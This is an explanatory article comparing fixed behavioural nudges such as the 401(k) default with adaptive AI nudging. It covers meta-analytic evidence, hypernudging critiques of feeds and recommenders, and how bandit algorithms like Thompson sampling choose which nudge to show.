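# Adaptive AI nudging compared with fixed nudges

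## What is a nudge, and how well do fixed nudges work?

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leads people to choose differently, while every option stays open and prices stay roughly the same. For example, a cafeteria can nudge its customers by moving fruit to eye level, whereas banning cake would remove an option. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Governments, employers and companies have since applied the idea to pensions, tax letters, school meals and online shops. Most of these nudges are fixed, meaning that a form, letter or shelf layout is designed in advance and is the same for everyone. In AI nudging, an algorithm uses data about each person to choose, time or write the nudge, and keeps revising its choices as people respond. Researchers still disagree about how well fixed nudges work.

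### The definition and the philosophy behind it

Every choice is presented in some arrangement. A menu has to list one dish first, and a blank box on an enrolment form has to mean either yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein named this arrangement choice architecture. The choice architect is the person, organisation or software that sets it.

*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes in full Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which begins with "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way". A redesign that changes behaviour in an unpredictable direction is therefore not a nudge. The definition also excludes bans, because a nudge works without "forbidding any options", and fines, taxes and subsidies, because a nudge leaves economic incentives more or less unchanged. Finally, a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". An online subscription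 that customers can cancel only by telephone on weekday mornings forbids nothing and adds no charge, but it fails this last requirement because cancelling is inconvenient.

It is not always clear what counts as a nudge. Some writers include speed humps because they slow drivers without forcing them to, but Mills doubts the example because a driver who ignores the hump may damage the car. Sunstein (2026) gives clearer examples in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, such as a GPS device, an allergy label and a text message about the next day's doctor's appointment. He calls labels, warnings and reminders educative nudges, and changes such as automatic enrolment in free school lunches architectural nudges.

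Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging as "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalistic because it steers people towards choices that should improve their lives, and libertarian because anyone who prefers another option can still easily take it. They add that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", so that it doesn't serve the tastes of whoever designs it. An employer who signs staff up for a pension meets this standard if most of them want to save and never get round to it, but an employer who steers them into an overpriced fund to earn a commission fails it.

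This standard is part of the philosophy, not the definition, so a shop that nudges customers into purchases they later regret is still nudging. Sunstein accepts that companies' nudges help some people and hurt others. The standard is also hard to apply, because people may judge a choice differently ten years later, and someone with no settled view may adopt whatever the default suggests. Critics object from opposite sides. Riccardo Rebonato attacks architectural nudges on libertarian grounds, while Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues for mandates and bans.

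### Automatic enrolment in retirement saving

Automatic enrolment in 401(k) plans is probably the most famous fixed nudge. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a tax-favoured account into which an employee pays a share of salary and to which the employer often adds a matching sum. Traditionally, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. Under automatic enrolment, the company signs up each new employee, who can then opt out.

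Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health-care and insurance company that made this switch on 1 April 1998. From then on, the company enrolled new hires in the plan at 3% of pay, all invested in a money market fund, unless they declined. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time, and the matching rules and investment menu did not change. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the switch with people hired in the year before, when each group had been in the job for 3 to 15 months. In the automatically enrolled group, 86% were saving in the plan, compared with 37% in the earlier group.

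The company did not assign employees to the two groups at random, so some other change might explain the gap. It had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the day it introduced automatic enrolment. Madrian and Shea checked whether this mattered by comparing two groups hired earlier, who had faced different waiting periods and no automatic enrolment. At the same tenure, 48.7% of one group and 49.4% of the other participated, so the default is by far the most likely cause of the gap. They estimated that automatic enrolment would eventually raise participation across the whole company by 25 percentage points. Earlier studies had estimated that financial education at work raised participation by 8 to 12 points. One had estimated an increase of about 10 points from a 50% employer match, though that effect vanished when its author controlled for differences between employers.

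The default also set how much most people saved. Of the automatically enrolled savers, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with only about one in ten other savers. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as the company's advice. In the 2001 version of their paper, excerpted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), they warn that after only a few years, people who stay at a low default may have saved less in total than they would have under a plan that made them choose.

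Later work has lowered the long-run estimate. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the saving rate, or both. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the money left in the system when the job ended. That rate rose by 0.6 percentage points of income, both at the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone and on average across all nine firms and all the policies. The methods of the early studies would have put the average across all nine firms at 2.6 points.

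Much of the effect is lost because employees who weren't automatically enrolled eventually join anyway, and they raise their contribution rates faster than those who were. Job changes also account for a good deal of the loss, because many people leave before they are entitled to the employer's full match, and leavers cash out 42% of their balances. Only 40% of the employees still present on the date of the first scheduled automatic increase accepted it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms is a small sample, but larger datasets show cash-outs on a similar scale.

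The 1998 result still stands, because the two studies measure different things. Enrolment takes one decision, which lasts until somebody reverses it, whereas a sufficient pension takes decades of contributions through several jobs. In *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in general terms. They predict that choice architecture will work well for behaviours that sustain themselves once chosen, and poorly for those a person has to keep repeating against competing demands. They add that nobody has yet tested this prediction directly.

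### How a fixed nudge is made

The 401(k) default came from a company's benefits policy. A more typical fixed nudge starts with someone's theory about what holds people back. For example, a city official may suspect that residents ignore a payment notice because the amount due appears only on the second page. The official and a behavioural scientist write a new version, then run a randomised trial in which they send each resident either the old notice or the new one at random. If more people pay after getting the new notice, and the difference is too large to be chance, the new version caused the increase. The city can then send it to everyone.

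Governments have set up specialist teams, known as nudge units, for this work. Most of their nudges are modest, such as a reworded letter, a postcard or an email.

One strength of this method is that the public receives the same text that the trial tested, so the trial's result is a fair forecast as long as the people and circumstances stay similar. Mills makes the related point that a laboratory finding is only a prediction about the field. The drawback is that learning stops at the roll-out. If the new notice works on homeowners but annoys tenants, it will keep doing both until someone runs another trial.

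### How large are the effects?

*The effectiveness of nudging*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues, pools the results of many earlier studies. Its corrected dataset covers 447 effects from 212 publications, with an average effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between the nudged and comparison groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that the average nudged person scores higher than about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged. That is a large effect for an intervention that may require only a new paragraph in a letter.

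Journals prefer positive results. A small trial gives a noisy estimate, so only a large estimate, often inflated by chance, will reach statistical significance. If researchers and journals publish the significant results and not the others, the published average is too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines many models of this bias, giving the most weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

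| Kind of nudge | Average d, uncorrected | Average d, corrected (95% interval) | Evidence on the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | Undecided |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | Strongly favours zero |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | Undecided |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | Moderately favours zero |

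The title of the reanalysis is stronger than its results justify. Across all nudges, the data fit "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, so they don't show that nudges fail. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence for an effect. The evidence was stronger for structural nudges, which include defaults, than for other types.

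Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got similar averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on how much the effects varied between studies. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the studies' effects would lie within one standard deviation of 0.08, a range from strong success to strong backfire. Some of that variation may come from the bias. Defaults are the only kind of nudge they name as an exception to their pessimism.

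*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026), a recent defence of nudging, also starts from this spread. In the Mertens data, 91% of the estimates are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so when they place its centre near zero, they imply that many negative results went unpublished. The same data would also arise if most nudges had slight positive effects, a few had large ones, and few results went unpublished. The data alone don't show which explanation is right.

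That is a sound objection to reading the near-zero average as a finding that nudges do nothing. The defence also includes an average for the positive half of each fitted curve, 0.44 in one model and 0.26 in another. These figures are not very reassuring, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about four-fifths of the curve's standard deviation, so they mostly reflect how wide the spread is. A city choosing a new letter does not know in advance whether its effect will fall in the positive half. A separate estimate by Replication Index, which does not use the bell curve, is more useful. It is that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat.

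A cleaner way to avoid publication bias is to study a complete set of trials, including the failures. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained all 126 trials run by two of the largest American nudge units, covering 23 million people, and compared them with nudge trials published in academic journals. The average nudge in the journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, a third more than in the comparison groups. The average in the nudge units was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos calculate that selective publication in the journals, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, and that differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. They also asked people to guess the nudge units' results. Most guessed too high, though practitioners came very close.

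The 1.4-point figure is about the best available guide to the effect of an ordinary government letter or email. It doesn't apply to defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos left out of the comparison. The effect is large enough to matter, because a million letters would lead 14,000 more people to pay the bill or claim the benefit, at almost no cost.

Larger syntheses have since also found a fair-sized average effect that shrinks after correction. In the widest one on nudges alone, Hu and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and some 30 million participants. As Conti and colleagues summarise it, the average effect was d = 0.27, which survived one family of bias corrections but fell to 0.004 under another that adjusts for the tendency of small studies to show bigger effects. Hu and colleagues caution that the second kind can overcorrect. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis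 of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 6,327 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after, but those trials tested financial incentives and skills training as well as nudges.

The results are worse for climate-related behaviour. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of how information, appeals, social comparison and similar measures affect household behaviour, and found a corrected average effect of zero. That finding depends almost entirely on one model of small-study effects, and the evidence is inconclusive without models of that type. Only 11 of the estimates concern nudges in the narrow sense, and their corrected average was 0.17 in the desired direction, with an interval from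 zero to 0.45. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial would need at least 40,100 participants to reliably detect the small uncorrected effect found in the largest studies.

Some methodologists think it is a mistake to look for an average effect of nudges. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that such averages mix invalid tests with results that have no common scale. For example, Replication Index traced the largest effect in the Mertens dataset, d = 3.08, to a study of a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days than on others. Customers who cleared their plates all got the same maximum score for the main dish. This reduced the variation between individuals, which inflated d because d is calculated by dividing by that variation. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. It is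 also debatable whether a bigger portion is a nudge. A city cannot predict the effect of its next letter from an average that combines bigger portions with reminder texts and pension defaults.

### Heterogeneity

Results vary between studies of different nudges, but people within a single trial also respond differently to the same nudge. A trial's average effect doesn't show this variation. Suppose a letter raises payment by 1.4 percentage points. It may have persuaded 14 people in every thousand to pay and left the rest as they were, or it may have persuaded 50 and put off 36 who would otherwise have paid. Sunstein has called this the problem of heterogeneity, and Mills notes that a nudge that helps a population on balance may greatly benefit some members and harm others.

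The 401(k) default both helped and harmed employees within one workforce. Before the switch, participation among recent hires ranged from 13% to 68% across pay bands. Afterwards, it ranged from 80% to 95%. The default raised participation most in the pay bands where employees had been least likely to save.

The default also seems to have changed how much some people saved who would have joined the plan anyway. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Most of that drop is harmless, because the plan now included many people who were contributing 3% and would otherwise have contributed nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated that the default had drawn in an extra 48.5% of new hires and that another 4.4% would have chosen a 3% rate without it, so about 53% should have been contributing 3%. The actual share was 65.1%. The extra 12.2% of new hires had apparently settled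 at 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate.

That is about one new hire in eight, and a third of the number who would have joined without any nudge. Most of them were probably saving less than they otherwise would have, because employees who signed up on their own mostly chose 6% or more. They may well have been worse off by their own standards. A default rate that varied from person to person might have prevented this.

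This does not show up in the overall average. Average saving per new hire, calculated by multiplying the share of employees in the plan by their average contribution, rose from about 2.7% of pay before the switch to about 3.8% after it, which looks like a success. The company also could not have identified the employees the switch left worse off, because its records held only the rate each person ended up with, not the rate they would have chosen under the old form.

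## How does AI nudging differ from a fixed nudge?

AI nudging differs from a fixed nudge, such as the 3% pension default, mainly in that it varies between people and changes as they respond. Each of these features can occur without the other, and without speed or secrecy, though writers often group them all together. For example, a nudge can be tailored to each person without AI, and one that changes every few minutes can still be the same for everybody.

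### From personalised defaults to hypernudges

Personalised nudging started as a way to improve defaults. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compared giving everyone the same default, making everyone choose, and giving each person their own default. In *Deciding by Default*, he explains that choosing takes time and nobody could cope with having to choose everything, while a single default saves time but suits some people badly. A personalised default could save time and make fewer mistakes. The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules* describes a talk in which he suggested building such defaults from people's past choices, and gives Amazon's book recommendations as an example.

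In 2014 the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz wrote about using big data (very large collections of records) to personalise default rules and disclosures. A personalised default doesn't have to keep changing. An employer could set a suitable default pension contribution rate for each recruit on the first day and never change it.

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) emphasized continuous change. She coined the word for systems that use data about people to keep rearranging the options in front of them. She limits it to systems that guide a decision but leave the last step to the person, such as a search engine that ranks web pages. Lending software that approves or refuses loans by itself is therefore not a hypernudge.

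In Yeung's account, AI nudging uses data about people in three ways. The system adjusts what it shows a person next based on their behaviour and surroundings. The choice architect also receives the data, and can store them and use them for other purposes. Finally, the system adjusts what each user sees based on trends across all users, so a driver may get a new route because hundreds of other drivers have slowed down ahead.

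Yeung also stresses reach. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas a single hypernudge from Facebook can affect millions of users at once. Fixed nudges can also reach millions of people, as government letters do, so the difference in reach is smaller than it seems. But AI can tailor a nudge to each person and adjust it according to their response, which would be hard for a city to do with a million letters.

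Later writers on hypernudging picked out three features: dynamism, predictive capacity and hiddenness. Mills asked which of these features ordinary nudges lack. He split dynamism into personalisation and real-time change, and concluded that personalisation is not new because ordinary nudges can also be personalised. Hiddenness is not a clear difference either. Several experiments have found that nudges still work when people know about them, although the philosopher Luc Bovens had argued that they "work best in the dark". The remaining differences were real-time change and the better predictions that frequent feedback makes possible. Mills therefore defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

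*An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023) uses the term "AI-nudging" for much the same thing. It contrasts AI-nudging with the static nudges in most of the literature and defines it by its use of large amounts of data to provide "personalized, dynamic feedback and interfaces". Ganapini adds in a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Ethical Control and Trust with Marianna B. Ganapini*, that such a nudge may not have an explicit designer.

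### A scale from fixed to generated nudges

*The Three Waves of Digital Nudging* (Beermann, 2025) divides digital nudges into static, personalised and dynamic ones. These types appeared in roughly that order, but their properties also occur in other combinations. For example, an electronic motorway sign that recommends a detour when traffic builds up can change within minutes, but it shows every driver the same message. It is clearer to ask separately whether a nudge differs between people, whether and how fast it changes, who selects it, and whether its content already exists or is new.

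| Example | Does it differ between people? | When does it change? | Who or what selects it? | Where does the content come from? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pension default for all | No | When the employer revises the plan, perhaps after years | Benefits staff | One rule that staff wrote in advance |
| Texts about a student-aid form | Yes, by progress on the form | At the next scheduled text | A short script | A few texts that people wrote in advance |
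| Satellite navigation | Yes, by position and destination | Within seconds | A routing algorithm | Standard instructions applied to a map |
| Ranked news feed | Yes, by the user's behaviour and other people's | As new data arrive | A ranking algorithm | Posts that already exist |
| Messages from a language model | Yes, if the model receives data on each person | From one message to the next | The model, under its operator's instructions | New text each time |

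In *Customized Nudging to Improve FAFSA Completion and Income Verification*, Page, Castleman and Meyer (2019) tested the student-aid texts across several American school districts. The texts concerned the FAFSA, the form students file to get federal financial aid for college. According to Mills, they prompted students who hadn't started the form to begin, prompted those who had done part of it to finish, and reminded those who had finished to have any additional documents ready. The texts improved both completion of the form and entry to college. They required only the districts' existing text-message system and a short script to read the status of each application. Mills calls this "crude" personalisation, borrowing the word from Porat and Strahilevitz.

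Mills does not count these texts as a hypernudge, mainly because they change slowly. They go out at set intervals, such as once a week, whereas a navigation app updates its instructions as the car moves. The app also uses more kinds of data, including traffic reports. Each speed suits its task, since filling in a form with fixed requirements and a deadline months away doesn't require second-by-second advice. But a system that nudges more often gets more responses to learn from.

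Speed alone is a poor way to distinguish AI nudges from fixed ones, though. If the school districts ran their script every second, it would still apply the rule its programmer wrote and send the same few messages. A basic navigation app also follows a fixed rule. It calculates the quickest route from wherever the car is, and a driver's refusals don't change that rule. A news feed that learns from clicks differs from both because the clicks change the rule itself, so the same behaviour by the same user could lead to a different selection next year.

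### The choice architect as a selector

Mills and Sætra (2022) argue in *The autonomous choice architect* that a choice architect's job consists mostly of selecting. If so, an algorithm can take over the job. A choice architect selects which option to encourage from a set, and may also select a method of encouraging it, such as a default, a reminder or a remark about what other people do. For example, an employer might select a 6% pension rate as the option and a default as the method. The right selection is the one the architect expects to do most for a goal set beforehand.

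This leaves out the imagination that goes into inventing a nudge, as Mills and Sætra acknowledge. They claim only that a computer can choose among the components once people have designed them. A computer has an advantage here because a human team can't study every person separately and usually has to settle for one design. According to a 2015 report that Mills and Sætra cite, Facebook's algorithm picked around 300 posts a day for a typical user from about 1,500 candidates, which no team of people could do in the time the app takes to load.

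Mills and Sætra use a restaurant menu to illustrate how design decisions pass from people to AI. In the manual version, someone decides the order of the dishes and prints the menu. In the automated version, digital menus switch from a daytime to an evening layout at 5 p.m., but a person still chose both layouts and the time. In the AI version, each customer gets a separate menu on a phone app. A deep-learning system, which finds patterns in data by methods that people can rarely retrace, arranges each menu to maximise long-term profit. Nobody at the company chose the menu a particular customer sees, and nobody can explain why it is arranged that way.

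One view is that people are still responsible for a restaurant menu arranged by an AI system, because they programmed the system, chose to use it there, told it to pursue profit, decided which parts of the menu it could change, and influenced the data it learned from. This is persuasive, but responsibility for a system is less direct than responsibility for a particular menu. For example, a manager can defend installing the software without being able to tell a customer why the desserts came first.

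Some algorithms only advise a choice architect. Mills and Sætra describe a system that uses published research to predict how well a technique will work in a given setting. For example, it might predict that goal-setting in a care home will lead 5% of a group aged 68 to 79 to stop smoking for at least three months. The choice architect then decides whether to try the technique. An online shop's recommender goes further by putting its selection directly on the customer's screen.

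The selector account doesn't address whether the goal is a good one. Mills and Sætra generally call a nudge effective if it gets a large share of people to take the option that the architect wants. An algorithm can measure this directly from clicks or purchases, but clicks don't show whether people are better off as judged by themselves, which is Thaler and Sunstein's standard. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* separately examines how far AI can help to identify people's preferences and how far it can match nudging techniques to different people. A company could do the matching very well without trying to identify preferences.

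Language models are harder to fit into this account. In 2022, Mills and Sætra wrote that people still did the creative part of nudge design, although online sellers were already generating T-shirts and mugs automatically. A language model can write a new reminder for every person. In a sense it still selects, because it picks each word from a vocabulary. But nobody could read every message it might produce, whereas a school district can read all its student-aid texts before sending any.

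### What happens after a refusal

Yeung illustrates the difference between static and dynamic nudges with a speed hump and Google Maps. A driver can ignore either one, by taking the hump at speed or by turning right when the app says left. The app then works out a route from the car's new position and issues another instruction, perhaps to make a U-turn, whereas the hump "does not chase the driver down the road", as Mills puts it. Mills also gives the example of organ donation, where people who decline to become donors when they pass their driving test are not approached later with a smaller request, such as donating only their kidneys.

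According to Mills, a hypernudge continues until the person either accepts the outcome or abandons the system. Fixed nudges can also persist. For example, a tax office may send a second letter to people who ignore the first, but it wrote that letter in advance and sends them all the same one. An adaptive system uses a refusal as information about the person to help choose the next attempt.

Satellite navigation is a favorable example because this persistence is often welcome there. The driver picked the destination, so each new instruction serves something the driver still wants, and the app soon drops a rejected route. A video app may also respond to a skipped clip by offering another, but the company picked the goal, which may be to keep the user watching for as long as possible. A user who wants to go to bed then has to refuse every new clip.

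### Mills's three burdens

Mills describes three burdens that hypernudges place on people. One is the burden of avoidance, the effort of refusing repeatedly. Each refusal takes only a little effort, but the total grows with the number of nudges. Often people can stop the nudges altogether only by quitting the service, and quitting Facebook or TikTok also means losing its social side. Mills compares repeated nudging to nagging, which researchers class as a dark pattern, an interface design that leads people to act against their own interests or intentions.

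Even weak nudges could add up in this way. Suppose each nudge persuades 1.4% of the people who have refused so far, a figure borrowed from the average gain in DellaVigna and Linos's nudge-unit trials. After 50 nudges, about half would have given in, because the share still refusing would be 0.986^50, or roughly 0.49. The real share persuaded would probably be lower, since people get used to prompts and those still refusing are the hardest to persuade.

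The burden of understanding is the difficulty of working out how and why a system is nudging. One proposal for reducing it is to let users adjust a feed's ranking formula. Mills writes a simple version as Score = Ax + By + Cz, where x, y and z might be a post's likes, recency and similarity to posts the user has engaged with before, and A, B and C are weights that add up to 100%. A user could set the weight on likes to 50% and on recency to 25%. Even then, the user wouldn't know how the company measures similarity, and the number of likes would depend on what other people do. Real formulas may be far longer. In 2013 the engineering manager for Facebook's feed said that the feed used up to 100,000 variables.

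However, a few variables may largely determine what users see. Mills cites a journalist's analysis from 2014 in which five variables explained 75% of the variation in Facebook's ranking, though he doubts that this figure would hold up statistically. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* explained a similar share of TikTok's with watch time alone. If these results are even roughly right, users can at least learn which variables matter most to a system's recommendations, which is probably more useful than knowing why they saw a particular clip.

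Users bear the burden of experimentation while an AI system learns which nudges work. Companies don't know in advance which data will help them personalise a nudge, so they have a reason to collect as much as they can, which reduces users' privacy. The system also has to try things that may turn out badly. Mills reports that TikTok periodically shows people videos they may not like to learn more about those people. He also cites a claim by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger that Google Maps sends some drivers along worse routes to gather data on poorly mapped roads.

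Mills's other example is Facebook's mood experiment. As Yeung describes it, the company altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions they saw changed what they posted. This example is weaker because the experiment was a deliberate research study, and governments also experiment on people when they test letters. A letter trial ends once the city has chosen which letter to use, but an adaptive system has to keep trying alternatives for as long as it is learning, so its experiment on users may never end.

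### Is it still a nudge?

A news feed meets most of Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge. It forbids nothing, because users can still go to a friend's page and see the posts that the ranking left out, for free. Other uses of the same data fail the definition. Mills and Sætra mention AI systems that adjust dynamic pricing to a customer's spending habits, but a significant change in price is an economic incentive, not a nudge. The requirement that a nudge alter behaviour "in a predictable way" is harder to apply to a system that keeps revising its own methods.

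The requirement that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid" is the hardest to apply, because the answer depends on whether a person wants to avoid one suggestion or all of them. Ignoring one suggestion takes almost no effort, whether it comes from a navigation app or a news feed. A driver who knows the way also loses very little by switching off the navigation, but a user who leaves a social network to avoid its feed may lose touch with friends. If the network offered a one-tap switch to show posts in date order, people could avoid the ranking without leaving, and there would be a much stronger case for calling the feed a nudge. Whether a service meets the requirement therefore depends more on how the company builds it than on whether it uses AI.

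Mills and Sætra are more pessimistic. They suspect that automatic nudging may leave people free to "go their own way" in name only, because it can collect feedback and change the choice architecture so quickly that a person may never escape its influence. They suggest the word "nudgewashing" for coercion that its makers excuse by saying people could always have refused. Coercion seems too strong a word for a feed that anyone can close, but the excuse is still a bad one if closing the feed is the only way to refuse.

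Mills avoids some of this difficulty by arguing that a hypernudge is an arrangement of nudges rather than a type of nudge. An arrangement can have properties that its parts lack, just as a long staircase can be hard to climb even though each step is easy. Yeung's view is closer to this than her new word suggests. She writes that these systems ultimately rely on the "deceptively simple" mechanism of the nudge, and that they work by making some options more noticeable than others. Putting a video at the top of a screen uses the same human tendency as putting fruit at eye level.

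Others see AI nudging as a new kind of influence. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudging at first appeared to preserve liberty, but at the scale AI makes possible it threatens to erode autonomy, people's ability to direct their own lives. As a remedy, the paper proposes AI that helps people inquire for themselves, as in a Socratic dialogue. Simion (2025) describes digital environments that learn from people's behaviour, anticipate their preferences and readjust in real time. Simion thinks these environments influence what people come to care about as well as what they know. Ganapini's remark on Pondering AI about nudges without an explicit designer also supports this view, because the usual account of nudging assumes a choice architect with a particular result in mind.

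These views are compatible. Mills is right that a single suggestion in a feed is an ordinary nudge, while the worries about autonomy concern months of suggestions, each based on how the person responded to the last. Neither view shows that the whole sequence has a large effect, which only trials can establish. Testing one suggestion, as a city tests one letter, would reveal little about a feed, so researchers have to test the rule that selects the suggestions, and run the test long enough to see what the rule selects after people refuse earlier ones.

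## How does an adaptive system choose which nudge to show?

An adaptive system uses earlier responses to estimate which nudge will work best for a particular person at a particular moment. It usually shows that nudge but sometimes tries a less promising one to learn more about it, then updates its estimates based on what the person does. The rule it uses to choose is called its policy. The simplest policies choose from a few prewritten messages and optimize only for the immediate response. More complex policies also optimize for later effects, and some recent systems use a language model to write each message.

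### The loop

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe a version they built for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the app makes a decision in the same way:

1. It observes the context, such as the person's location, the temperature, and how much the person has walked in the past half-hour.
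2. It chooses an action, which is either to send a walking suggestion that suits the setting or to send nothing.
3. It records the response, which is the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes.
4. It updates the policy with the day's results, once each night.

Engineers write the context at decision t as Xₜ, the action as Aₜ and the reward as Rₜ. The reward is a score for the algorithm, not something the user receives. It might be 1 if someone opens a lesson and 0 if not. In HeartSteps it is the logarithm of the step count. The policy, π(a | x), is the probability of choosing action a in context x. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over n decisions, E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], where E is the average over all possible outcomes.

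In this notation, a fixed nudge is a policy that gives one action a probability of 1 in every context. A personalised nudge depends on x, and an adaptive system updates π as rewards come in. The operator decides what counts as reward, and the algorithm learns only about that. If the reward is half-hour step counts, it gets no information about whether people enjoy walking.

The action can be a whole ranked list instead of a message. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, point out that a recommender nudges people by leaving most options off the screen and putting some of the rest at the top. Ten videos can appear in more than 3.6 million different orders, so a system can't try them all and has to estimate the appeal of each video separately.

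### When does matching nudges to people pay?

Suppose an app can send either a planning prompt, which asks people to decide when they will exercise, or a social comparison, which tells them how much other people exercise. Its users fall into two groups that respond at different rates:

| Group | Planning prompt | Social comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 12% | 4% |
| The other 40% | 5% | 15% |

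If everyone gets the planning prompt, 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 5% = 9.2% respond. If everyone gets the social comparison, 8.4% do, so the planning prompt is the better fixed nudge. Giving each group the nudge that suits it would raise the response rate to 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 15% = 13.2%.

No real system matches everyone correctly. A system that matched everyone incorrectly would get a response rate of only 4.4%. If it matches a share q of each group correctly, the response rate is 4.4% + 8.8% × q. At 70% accuracy, the rate is about 10.6%, which achieves only a third of the possible gain over the fixed nudge. Below about 55% accuracy, matching does worse than sending everyone the planning prompt.

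It also matters which people the system misclassifies. A system that put everyone in the larger group would be right 60% of the time, but it would send only planning prompts and get the same 9.2% as the fixed nudge. Matching people to nudges also has no benefit if both groups respond best to the same nudge, however much their response rates differ.

The app's designers don't need to know in advance which group prefers which nudge, because the app can try both and compare the responses. If its data on users are too poor to tell the groups apart, a well-designed learning algorithm should end up sending the planning prompt to everyone.

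### Exploration and Thompson sampling

An app that tries both nudges will sometimes send the worse one. It can record how a person responds to the nudge it sent, but not how the same person would have responded to the other one at that moment. The company behind the 401(k) default had the same problem. More data of the same kind doesn't help. If an app has only sent planning prompts, sending a million more won't show how people respond to social comparisons.

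Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. Playing the machine that seems best is called exploitation, and trying the others is called exploration.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how an algorithm that doesn't explore can get stuck on the worst option. In one example, three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the algorithm starts by assuming 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above 50%, so it keeps choosing that option. The estimate settles near the true 70%, which is still higher than the untested guess of 50% for the others, so the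 algorithm may never discover that they are better.

A simple remedy is to choose a nudge at random in, say, one decision out of ten. But this wastes trials on options that the data have almost ruled out. Thompson sampling, a method proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, concentrates its exploration on options that could still turn out to be the best.

In another of the tutorial's examples, applied here to nudges, an app has sent nudge A 1,000 times and got 600 responses, nudge B 1,000 times and got 400, and nudge C only five times and got two. For each nudge, the app keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each response rate from 0 to 100% is. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape. Both start at 1, which makes every rate equally plausible. Each response adds 1 to α, and each non-response adds 1 to β. The estimated response rate is α / (α + β).

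Nudge A therefore has a Beta(601, 401) distribution, a narrow curve around 60%. Nudge C has a Beta(3, 4) distribution, a broad curve with an average of 3/7, or about 43%. Thompson sampling draws one random rate from each nudge's curve and sends the nudge with the highest draw. Nudge A has the highest draw about 82% of the time and C about 18%, while B almost never does. These are also the probabilities, given the data so far, that each nudge is the best.

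Suppose the app sends C again. If the person responds, the curve becomes Beta(4, 4), the estimate rises to 50%, and C's chance of being chosen next rises from 18% to about 29%. If the person doesn't respond, the curve becomes Beta(3, 5), the estimate falls to 37.5%, and C's chance drops to about 10%. A single response matters this much only because the app has so little data on C. Another response to nudge A would hardly change anything.

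The system explores less as the curves narrow, but many designers keep it from stopping entirely. HeartSteps, for example, keeps the probability of sending a suggestion away from both 0 and 1, so researchers can still compare what happened with and without a suggestion after the trial.

### Adding context

A contextual bandit bases its estimates on the person and the situation. With two groups and two nudges, it could keep four Beta distributions, one for each combination. But ten yes-or-no facts about a person create 1,024 combinations, and most would have too few people to learn from. So designers usually use a formula that combines the facts. In HeartSteps, the estimated benefit of sending a suggestion is a weighted sum of features of the current situation, so it can be high after a quiet morning and low after a long walk.

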